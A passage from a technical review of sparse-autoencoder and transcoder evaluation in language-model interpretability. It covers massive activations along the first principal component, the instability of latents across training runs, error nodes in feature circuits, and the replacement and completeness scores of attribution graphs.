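| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Excluding PC1 changes which dictionary looks best. Qwen's has by far the lowest total FVU and Gemma's has the highest, but outside PC1, Qwen's FVU is the highest of the five and Gemma's is lower than three of the other four. Comparing models by total FVU mostly reflects how extreme their massive activations are.

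These dictionaries have only four latents per dimension, so larger ones might have less error than the last column shows. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, doubling the number of latents lowered the FVU outside PC1 from 14.9% to 13.1%. Delisle and Tan also rebuilt each GPT-2 token from its 64 largest principal components other than PC1, which left 36% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, much more than the dictionaries did.

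Many published dictionaries avoid most of the problem because of how their makers prepared the activations. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries rescale every token's activation to the same length, so a few long activations can't dominate. For one of these dictionaries, the FVU outside PC1 was 1.03 times the total FVU on the rescaled activations but 10.9 times the total on the original ones. The typical ratio was also close to 1 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the two collections that Engels and colleagues used to split the remainder, so PC1 should have little effect on their curves.

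The ratio was about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Alibaba's models, it was about 99 when Delisle and Tan scored all tokens. Qwen Scope's training had excluded extremely long activations. When Delisle and Tan removed activations more than five times the median length, about 0.8% of the total, the ratio for Qwen Scope fell to about 1.03. A score for these dictionaries is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the rule for which tokens to include.

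### Why deleting one latent can be misleading

Massive activations also distort a common way of finding a dictionary's most important latents, which is to delete each one from the reconstruction in turn and measure how much the loss rises. Delisle and Tan did this for dictionaries trained on the same activations with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. They counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other dictionary.

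The latents that mattered most to the model were less likely than others to reappear in a second run, although they should be the easiest to find again. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Across the five most affected models, 5 to 11% of the top 50 were shared between runs, compared with 47 to 63% of the whole dictionary.

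A dictionary can rebuild an activation's component along PC1 with one latent that points along PC1, or with several that point partly sideways, as long as the sideways parts cancel. Suppose the component is 100, and two latents lie 60 degrees from PC1 on opposite sides. Each contributes 50 along PC1 and 87 sideways, in opposite directions, so together they rebuild the 100 exactly. Deleting one latent removes half of the signal and adds an error of 87 in a direction where the activation had no component. If the latents lie 80 degrees from PC1, the sideways error is 284.

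TopK training gives all these solutions the same score because it limits only the number of active latents. The sideways directions are arbitrary, so each training run can learn different ones. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. Each of their dictionaries had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents, and almost none appeared again in another run.

They checked this account by deleting only the part of each top-50 latent orthogonal to PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this raised the loss by 88 to 100% as much as deleting the whole latent did. The importance score therefore mostly measured the damage from breaking a cancellation that exists only inside the dictionary.

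PC1 still matters to the model. When Delisle and Tan deleted together 141 latents aligned with PC1 in Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose by 7.7. Deleting only the latents' components along PC1 raised it by 6.1, and deleting only the components perpendicular to PC1 raised it by 0.7.

This matters because researchers use such rankings to decide which latents to study. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 of each ranking and copied their values from one sentence into another to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, the edit never worked with the ordinary ranking, but it worked in 32% of cases when they left out latents that leaned towards PC1. The gain was smaller in GPT-2 (9%) and Qwen-2.5-7B (4%), so the corrected ranking is better but not a reliable way to control a model.

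### Removing the direction before fitting

Delisle and Tan's main remedy, the "bypass," subtracts each activation's PC1 component, trains the dictionary on what is left, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. With the bypass, the share of top-50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

Reconstruction also improved, but by very different amounts across models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the FVU outside PC1 fell by 34%, from 33% to 22%, and the extra loss from splicing in the reconstruction fell by 44%. In the other models, the FVU outside PC1 fell by less than 5% and the extra loss by at most 11%. Qwen probably gained more because its dictionary had been wasting more of its capacity. On ordinary tokens, about 27 of Qwen's 64 active latents leaned towards PC1, compared with about 3 of GPT-2's. On the tokens with massive activations, nearly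 all 64 leaned towards PC1 in both models.

The bypass carries one extra number per token, so Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison with 63 latents plus the PC1 component. This kept 99% of the gain in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68 to 80% in three other models. Like a dense channel beside the dictionary, the bypass passes part of the activation through without describing it. But it is only one direction, and researchers already partly understand the mechanism that produces its largest values.

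A researcher who already has a dictionary can get most of the benefit for rankings by excluding latents that lean towards PC1. This removed 0.7 to 3.9% of live latents, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 then recurred across runs.

Another remedy is to add a small L1 penalty to the TopK limit. In the two-latent example, two latents at 60 degrees to PC1 need a total strength of 200 to rebuild a component of 100, while one latent along PC1 needs only 100. The penalty grows with total strength, so it favors the single latent. Adding it to GPT-2's dictionary raised top-50 sharing from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. But instead of switching to a single aligned latent, the dictionary went from about 65 latents partly aligned with PC1 to about 1,300, most of which now recurred in other runs. The penalty seems to have worked by making different runs choose the same arrangement,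 which the two-latent example doesn't predict.

### Where the effect is weak

PC1 was least dominant in the two Gemma 2 models, where 87% and 92% of the top-50 latents recurred without correction. Pythia-1.4B was badly affected at its middle layer but not at its last, where PC1 held 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 recurred. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty shared at least 95% of their top-50 latents in every model tested.

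In some models, the effect depends almost entirely on the first token. Leaving it out reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. In GPT-2, leaving the first token out of the loss used for ranking raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. Delisle and Tan cut their texts off at 128 tokens, which makes first tokens common. Evaluations on long texts that skip the opening tokens should show a smaller effect in models where it depends on the first token.

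The method of deletion also matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's value with another of its own nonzero values, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred with the ordinary dictionary, nearly the same as the 85% with the bypass. In Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 27.5% with the ordinary dictionary and 95.5% with the bypass. Setting latents to zero therefore explains most of the instability in GPT-2's ranking but not in Pythia's.

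### Latents that differ between training runs

Researchers already knew that dictionaries are unstable across runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same data in the same order, but with different starting weights. They matched the latents of each pair one to one to maximize average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared only if the encoder and decoder both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared in a Pythia-160M dictionary with 32,768 latents, and 30% in a Llama 3 8B dictionary with 131,000. An earlier post from their research group, EleutherAI, gave 53% for Pythia-160M, so the exact figure is uncertain.

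Wider dictionaries and those with more active latents shared fewer latents, while longer training increased the overlap. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict where it fired with 87% accuracy. The closest latent in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on single characters inside longer words. One dictionary can therefore have a latent for a feature that another of the same size lacks, and some of that feature would then end up in the second dictionary's remainder. But the second dictionary may have covered the same text with latents that divide it differently, so the share of unmatched latents does not measure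 how much a dictionary misses.

Massive activations explain little of this wider instability, though they do explain why the latents that seemed most important were less stable than the rest. The tiles make up about 1% of live latents, and sharing across the whole dictionary was 44 to 68% with the bypass, about the same as before. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study in which single latents often failed to recur but the groups of directions they spanned mostly did.

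### Variance that hardly affects the output

Ordinary training rewards a dictionary for rebuilding variance that later layers ignore. Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries on what the model does with the reconstruction instead. Their end-to-end dictionaries minimise the KL divergence that splicing causes, plus an L1 penalty, while the model's own weights stay fixed. One risk is that the reconstruction could produce the right predictions by an unusual route through the later layers. A second version therefore also penalises differences between the spliced and normal activations at every later layer:

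loss = KL + sparsity penalty + β × average squared difference at later layers

The team compared these with ordinary dictionaries at the residual stream of GPT-2 small, starting from 46,080 latents each. At layer 6, an ordinary dictionary needed about 69 active latents per token to limit the rise in loss to about 0.145. The second version needed about 37 and raised the loss slightly less, by 0.125. Its latents were at least as easy to describe in words, but training took two to three and a half times as long.

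At layer 10, the researchers drew a map that placed latents with similar directions close together. One region held 593 latents from the ordinary dictionary and 2 from the second version. The 593 had no common meaning, but they all pointed partly away from PC1, which at this layer is almost exactly the direction of the massive activations on the first token. The second version reconstructed the first token's component along PC1 almost perfectly (correlation 0.996) but that of later tokens poorly (0.262).

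To see whether the poor reconstruction mattered, the researchers replaced the PC1 component on every token after the first with one taken from another text. The model's predictions changed by a KL of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 highest-variance directions. Some of the 593 latents had clear meanings of their own and were only tilted away from PC1, so not all of them were useless. The 593 made up under 2% of the ordinary dictionary's live latents, so they account for only part of its extra cost.

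End-to-end dictionaries would have a high FVU. At layer 10, the second version's reconstructions of later tokens were on average about a third as long as the original activations. The model can still work with these shorter activations, partly because layer normalisation cancels much of the change in length. A large remainder in such a dictionary may have little effect on the output, as Lee and Heimersheim also found when they lengthened these remainders.

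Training on the output does not guarantee that the latents match the model's features. Dictionaries trained on KL alone learned quite different latents from one seed to the next, which suggests that many sets of latents can produce the same predictions. Adding the penalty at later layers made the latents about as repeatable as an ordinary dictionary's. Both versions were trained to preserve the model's predictions, so their low KL is weaker evidence of a good explanation than the same KL would be for an ordinary dictionary.

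### A small component with a large effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an experiment in which a component with little variance largely determined the answer. For every token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers estimated a direction that tends to make the model produce that token now or later. They did this by averaging, over 1,000 prompts, the effect of small changes in an activation on the model's final layer. They use the name J-space for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

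They then took the model's activation just before it answered a request to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component was built from 16 token directions and typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance.

The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of its representation of the chosen item with the matching part of another item's. Replacing the J-space component brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest of the vector did so in only 5%, and even this small effect disappeared when they held the relevant J-space directions at their normal values. A dictionary that rebuilt only the 93% of such a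 vector outside the J-space would have an FVU of about 0.07 on it, but it would miss most of what decides the answer to this question.

The researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size, so the test compares the directions and not the components at their natural strength. A component with 6 to 7% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the rest, so the scaling made the J-space component nearly four times stronger relative to the rest than it normally is. The J-space also has an advantage on this task, because the method that finds it picks directions by their effect on which words the model produces, and the task is to produce a word.

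The other 93% may be essential for other tasks. In its summary, Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the J-space, its model Claude still spoke fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but lost more complex abilities. The swap figures come from Anthropic's proprietary models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. J-space readouts for some open models are public, so another team could try the same swap on those.

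## Removing the remainder from circuits

The size of the remainder is a poor guide to what a model loses without it, because a component with little variance can determine the answer to a question. A more direct test is to delete the remainder while the model performs one task and measure how much worse it does. Researchers usually run this test on a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular task.

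### Giving the remainder a node

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, represented the remainder as separate nodes in circuit diagrams. They fitted dictionaries to the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. They rewrote each activation as its reconstruction plus its remainder, which leaves the model's computation unchanged. The model becomes a graph whose nodes are the latents and the remainders (called error nodes) at each token. A latent's node is a single number, while an error node is a vector.

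To score the nodes, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The task score m was the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and the effect of a node a was

effect(a) = m(first prompt, with a set to its value on the second) − m(first prompt)

A node that carries the subject's number has a large effect, but a node with the same value on both prompts has no effect, even if the model's output depends on it.

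Running the model once for every node would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. Let x and x′ be the activations on the two prompts, and let g be the gradient of m at x. Then

change in m ≈ g · (x′ − x) = Σ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)(g · dᵢ) + g · (e′ − e)

Each term in the sum is the effect of one latent, except the last, which is the effect of the error node e. In this approximation, these effects add up exactly to the effect of replacing the activation. The calculation has to hold e fixed while a latent changes. Otherwise e, which is x − SAE(x), would change by an equal and opposite amount, and every latent would seem to have no effect.

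The estimates were accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so for their main experiments Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations. They averaged each node's effect over many prompt pairs and kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value. They chose the connections between nodes in a similar way.

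### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance the chosen nodes preserve by themselves:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(nothing))

To compute m(circuit), the researchers set every node outside the circuit to its average value at that position over the task's prompts. For m(nothing), they did this to every node. The averages keep what the prompts have in common, such as sentence structure, and remove what distinguishes one prompt from another. Completeness is the faithfulness formula applied to everything outside the circuit. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1. Its completeness score is near 0, because the model should do little of the task without the circuit.

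Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the model with every node ablated scores 0. If a circuit's latents alone score 0.8, they explain 20% of the performance. If adding the circuit's error nodes raises the score to 3.6, the circuit explains 90%.

Suppose the latents alone explain 20% of the performance, the error nodes alone score 0.4, or 10%, and the two together explain 90%. Adding the error nodes to the latents gains 70 points, while adding the latents to the error nodes gains 80. The 70 points can't be credited to the remainder alone, because most of the performance depends on having both groups.

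If a latent and the remainder both carry the plural signal and either is enough, the model fails only when both are deleted. Scoring nodes separately can therefore miss important ones. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a forum post, describes a method that instead learns jointly which latents to keep. The post reports that this works much better than thresholding separate scores, with one circuit reaching 95% faithfulness from fewer than 20 latents. Its dictionaries sit only at intervals in the residual stream, so a remainder could be lost in fewer places.

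### Circuits without their error nodes

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement, in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the model must ignore the nearer noun. A 2025 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* added Gemma 2 2B. About 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma. Explaining only half of the performance with neurons took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma.

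These counts favour the dictionaries, because one error node in Pythia-70M holds 512 numbers. The "neurons" were also coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, whereas the roughly 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues found sufficient to control agreement in another model were units inside MLPs. A circuit made of neurons has no remainder, so its faithfulness score doesn't depend on an undescribed part.

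Marks and colleagues therefore also evaluated their circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well a circuit of any size could perform. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm.

The quality scores of the Pythia-70M dictionaries show a similar difference between sites when a researcher splices in one dictionary at a time.

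| Site | Variance explained | Rise in loss after splicing | Loss recovered, against zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 | 93–99% |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 | 88–99% |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 | 92–97% |

Dictionaries for the residual stream explain about as much variance as the others, but splicing them in raises the loss much more. Replacing the whole stream changes much more than replacing one layer's output, and when residual error nodes are removed at every layer, the damage also accumulates. The larger drop from removing these nodes is therefore not evidence that the residual remainder holds more of the task's computation per unit of variance.

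In the completeness test, however, deleting a few of the circuit's latents eliminated performance on the task, even when every error node stayed in place. Circuits without the residual remainder also performed badly. This resembles the example in which most of the performance depends on having both the latents and the remainder, so it would be wrong to assign each a fixed percentage of the performance.

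The diagrams the researchers labelled by hand account for less of the model's behaviour than the larger circuits do. For agreement across a relative clause, they chose circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of about 21%. They also noticed that error nodes made up a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better dictionaries. Some of the error nodes' effect must therefore come from the dictionary, and better training might reduce it.

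### Collapse and recovery in Gemma 2 2B

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, by Taras Kutsyk, Tim Hua and two colleagues, examines one of these tasks more closely in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries. Given a prompt such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to continue with "go" rather than "goes".

Hua noticed that averaging faithfulness over individual prompts is a problem because the denominator is close to zero when the model barely prefers the right verb. If the full model scores 0.5, the empty circuit 0.3 and the circuit 1.3, the faithfulness is 5. When Hua kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts with a full-model score above 4, the average faithfulness of a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. Marks and colleagues averaged m over all the prompts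 before dividing, so a few prompts with near-zero denominators would distort their score much less.

On the filtered prompts, Kutsyk set the residual stream's error nodes at the last token to their averages in every layer except the last two, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring the 25 highest-scoring latents around layers 18 and 19 to their values in the undamaged model raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85. In a variant that set the error nodes to zero, restoring 100 latents per layer from layer 16 to layer 19 raised faithfulness to 1.0. Kutsyk writes in the post's summary that restoring a narrow group of latents completely undoes the damage, but this happened only in the zeroing variant.

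The restoration tested whether the remainder contains partly built features. In the circuit diagram, a long chain of error nodes leads to a latent at layer 18 that represents a plural subject. Kutsyk suspected that the model builds some features gradually over several layers, which is called cross-layer superposition. A dictionary fitted to one layer might miss the partly built versions and leave them in the remainder. If so, deleting the error nodes should prevent the later latents from forming, and putting those latents back should repair the model.

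The outcome fits the idea, but it also fits several others. The restored latents carry the subject's number late in the network, close to where the model chooses the verb, so restoring them should repair most kinds of earlier damage, including damage unrelated to half-built features. The error nodes could also contain complete features that the dictionaries missed. Kutsyk considers this the obvious alternative, though he finds it odd that about a dozen dictionaries in a row would miss a feature as common as verb agreement. The experiment does show that much of the damage reaches the output through a fairly small set of latents.

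He also deleted the error nodes over shorter runs of layers. For short runs before about layer 10, faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1. Deleting the error nodes in layers 11 to 18 did the most damage, reducing faithfulness to about 0.3. Over runs of eight layers, deleting error nodes reduced faithfulness more than deleting latents with a larger total estimated effect. But later parts of a network can compensate when earlier parts fail, so the damage from a deletion may understate how much the model normally relies on the deleted part.

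### Probing the remainder

Hua tried to find out what information the remainder holds. He suspected that it might store logical combinations of features, such as "exactly one of these two statements is true". A network might use these combinations in its computation, but they could be too rare and faint for a dictionary to learn.

He trained separate linear probes on the activation, the reconstruction and the remainder for statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Azerbaijan". A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a yes-or-no property from a weighted sum of a list of numbers. The properties included whether Alice was speaking, whether the statement was true, and whether exactly one of those was the case.

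Probes on the full activation did best once Hua trained the probes using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which raised accuracy for every source. Hua had first used AdamW with default settings, and the remainder had seemed to be the best source. Its probes recovered the combinations more accurately than the reconstruction's probes did, but they also read simple properties more accurately than probes on the full activation. That was suspicious because the remainder is only part of the activation. The remainder was about half as long as the activation, and AdamW with default settings was sensitive to length.

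The probes show that the remainder contains readable information about these properties, but not that it holds more than the named latents do or that later layers use it. When Hua used the probes' directions to push the model towards calling a statement true or false, the direction from the remainder worked less well.

### A dictionary built from known answers

The circuit experiments compare a dictionary with the full model, so they do not show how well a short list of features could have done. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a reference dictionary by hand for one task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had mapped the groups of attention heads (the parallel units within an attention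 layer) that GPT-2 small uses for this task.

Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three facts: which name is the answer, which name appears twice, and which of the two comes first. For each possible value of each fact, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. They then rebuilt an activation by adding the vectors for its prompt's three values to the overall average. These vectors form a dictionary in which every unit has a known meaning and only three are active at a time.

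They measured the logit difference D, the log probability of the right name minus that of the repeated name, averaged over prompts. It was about 3.3 in the undamaged model. For sufficiency, they replaced the activations in a group of heads with their reconstructions and divided the new D by the normal one. For necessity, they removed the reconstruction and kept the remainder, adding it to the overall average:

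necessity = 1 − |D(average + remainder) − D(average)| ÷ |D(normal) − D(average)|

Suppose D is 3.3 normally, 0.3 with only the average and 0.9 with the average plus the remainder. The remainder restores 0.6 of the 3.0 lost, so necessity is 1 − 0.6 ÷ 3.0, or 0.8. A low score would mean that the remainder can do much of the task without the dictionary.

The hand-built dictionary did well on both tests. Sparse autoencoders trained only on prompts from this task did clearly worse, and those trained on general web text did worse still. The gap was also large when the researchers edited activations to try to change one fact, such as the answer's name. With the hand-built dictionary, swapping one unit for another gave the same prediction as swapping the whole activation more than 80% of the time. With the general-text autoencoders, edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable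 effect, and sometimes replaced almost the whole reconstruction. The general-text autoencoders did no better than autoencoders trained on the task with their directions frozen at random starting values.

Shi and colleagues note that common evaluations can fail to distinguish trained directions from nearly random ones. The editing test did distinguish them among autoencoders trained on the task, where the frozen ones did much worse.

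The general-text autoencoders were weak. On ordinary text, most used only 2 to 12 latents per token and recovered 40 to 90% of the loss against mean ablation, and the team had not tuned them thoroughly. In a 2025 version of the study, some newer types of autoencoder trained on the task, including TopK, worked about as well for editing as the hand-built dictionary. The 2024 gap is therefore partly due to how researchers trained dictionaries at the time.

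Makelov and colleagues also found a task feature that the dictionaries tended to miss. In one attention head, both the answer's name and the repeated name affected the prediction, and removing either changed D by about 0.5. The autoencoders learned many latents for particular answer names but few for particular repeated names, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When they shrank the answer-name vectors, more latents for repeated names appeared. A dictionary can therefore miss something the model uses because something else in the same activation is slightly stronger. The missed information may not all have gone into the remainder, since latents that did not match a single name may have captured some of it.

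### Missing computation or abnormal activations

A large drop in performance after removing the remainder could mean that the remainder carries information the task needs, or only that later layers handle bare reconstructions badly.

The best evidence that information is missing is the earlier finding that copying in the remainder from a prompt with the other subject number pushes the model towards the other verb. Swapping a remainder that was the same on every prompt would have no effect, so this one must carry some information about number.

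However, that information may come from a feature the dictionary already has. Gemma Scope reconstructions are too short, so a latent may capture only part of its feature's strength. If a plural feature has strength 10 and its latent contributes 9, the remainder contains the other 1. Swapping remainders would then move the verb in the right direction even though the dictionary already includes the feature. The same shortfall could recur at layer after layer, which might explain why error nodes in the diagram connect so strongly to one another.

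Other results fit the second explanation better. Deleting error nodes across eight layers did more harm than deleting latents with a larger total estimated effect. Setting error nodes to zero also usually did more harm than setting them to their averages, while the choice made little difference for latents. Kutsyk takes this as rough evidence that the remainder holds information common to all the task's prompts. But removing a constant offset that later layers are merely adapted to would produce the same result.

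Restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, as a commenter on the post proposed, would show which part the circuit needs. A more direct control would replace the remainders at all the affected layers at once, using remainders from another sentence with the same subject number, remainders from a sentence with the opposite number, or random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real remainders. If only the first replacement preserved performance, the remainder would be supplying the subject's number. If all three did, it would mainly be keeping activations normal. If none did, the remainder would have to match the particular sentence, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

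Even a clear result for the first replacement would not show whether the number information came from a missing feature or from a known one that was underestimated. Rescaling the active latents to fit each activation as closely as possible before measuring the remainder would remove most of that underestimate. Kutsyk and his colleagues also lacked a comparison they wanted, with error nodes whose content was known. Researchers could make such nodes by deleting latents unrelated to verb agreement until the remainder grew by a chosen amount. If removing the enlarged remainder did as much extra harm as its length would predict, much of the original collapse would probably be due to abnormal activations rather than lost computation.

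## How much computation passes through error nodes

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations at one point, but they don't show how the latents there produce the latents at the next point. An MLP usually lies in between, and its response to one latent depends on all the others, which is why Marks and colleagues had to estimate effects from gradients. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to produce an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

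With transcoders at every layer, a researcher can trace a model's answer back to the words of the prompt and measure how much of the influence on that answer comes from computation the transcoders missed.

### Replacing the MLPs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. At layer 3, for example, the latents a₃ and the imitated MLP output ŷ₃ are

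a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, E₃ is that layer's encoder, and D₁₃ holds the directions in which layer 1's latents write to layer 3. Training minimises the squared error of the imitated outputs, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Cross-layer transcoders suit networks that strengthen the same feature over several layers, because they may need only one latent for that feature, while a per-layer transcoder needs a new one at each layer.

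The Anthropic team trained these dictionaries on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. The largest dictionary for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and left about 21.7% unexplained.

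A replacement model uses the imitated outputs in place of every MLP. The largest one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. Part of the mismatch comes from errors that build up across layers, because each layer's latents read from a residual stream that earlier replacements have already distorted.

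To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a local replacement model. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded the remainder at each layer and token, e = y − ŷ, where y is the true MLP output. They added e back as a constant and froze both the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws from the others, and the scaling factors in layer normalisation.

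Adding e back restores every MLP's true output, so each layer receives the same residual stream as in the original model, and the local model's prediction matches exactly, however poor the dictionary is. If no latent ever fired, ŷ would be zero and e would supply every MLP's entire output. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the latents explain anything, and it is more useful to measure how much of the computation passes through e.

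### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the remainders (as error nodes) and the candidate outputs. The edge from a latent s to a later latent t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of s and w(s→t) measures how far one unit of s pushes t. Freezing attention and normalisation makes all these effects linear, so the incoming edges of a latent add up exactly to its input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trail that reaches one stops there.

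The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, their default settings kept 55 nodes, and a looser setting kept 236. The graphs that people read therefore omit more computation than the error nodes account for.

### The replacement and completeness scores

For both scores, the researchers first take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for the node it enters, so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, and the strengths of all these paths also sum to 1.

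The replacement score is the share of path strength that runs from the tokens to the output without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

Take a graph with a token T, two latents A and B, an error node E and an output O. Suppose each step gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from E:

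| Node | Input from the chain | Input from E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 from T | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 from A | 0.2 |
| O | 0.8 from B | 0.2 |

Only the path from T through A and B to O avoids E. Its strength is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, so the replacement score is about 0.51. Every node with inputs gets 80% of its input from outside E, so the completeness score is 0.80.

Now suppose that A gets all of its input from E. No path from T reaches the output, so the replacement score falls to 0. The completeness score weights O by 1, B by 0.8 and A by 0.64, which are their influences on the output. It comes to (0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.64) ÷ 2.44, or about 0.59. The completeness score still counts the explained steps near the output, even though nobody could trace the answer back to the prompt.

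### How path length changes the score

Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with a set of per-layer transcoders on the 18-layer model. Each had 10 million latents in total.

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The paper's tables link the scores to the graph for a sentence about patent examiners and the path lengths to the graph for an analogy about capital cities, so the figures may describe those two prompts rather than all 260 in the test set. The researchers report, though, that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more on average than any other change they tried.

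The cross-layer transcoder has a much higher replacement score but almost the same completeness score. This can happen when paths are shorter. If one latent in the small graph replaces both A and B, the path from T to O has two steps instead of three. Each node after T still gets 20% of its input from E, so completeness stays at 0.80, but the replacement score rises from 0.51 to 0.64.

The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the published figures. If a share s of the input at each step is explained and a path has n steps, the replacement score should be near sⁿ. This gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer ones. If the per-layer paths also had 2.3 steps, their score would be about 0.56. On this crude estimate, which combines numbers from two prompts, path length accounts for about four-fifths of the gap.

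Shorter paths can still be an improvement. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, and the cross-layer graph replaced them with latents at layer 1. One missing latent would break such a path, so merging the latents makes the graph more robust and easier to read. But the replacement score would also rise if the dictionary skipped steps that the network takes.

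The number of active latents also affects the scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs. The design that shares a budget of 360 active latents per token across all layers scored highest, with 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. A JumpReLU design came second on replacement even though it had the worst reconstruction error. It had 452 active latents, which gave the graph more routes that avoid error nodes.

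*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph using all of a model's neurons has a replacement score of 1, because nothing is missing, although many of those neurons have several meanings. The score is meaningless in that case, so a fair comparison requires equal sparsity. With 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than MLPs cut down to their most active neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

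Scores from different models are hard to compare too. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores are well above Anthropic's, even though the dictionaries left 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained and Anthropic's left about 11.5%. Anthropic tested on prompts that were hard for the model, which may explain some of the difference. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also raises the possibility that tokens supply a smaller share of the influence in longer conversations, which would lower the replacement score even if the dictionary stayed the same.

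### What the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku leave out

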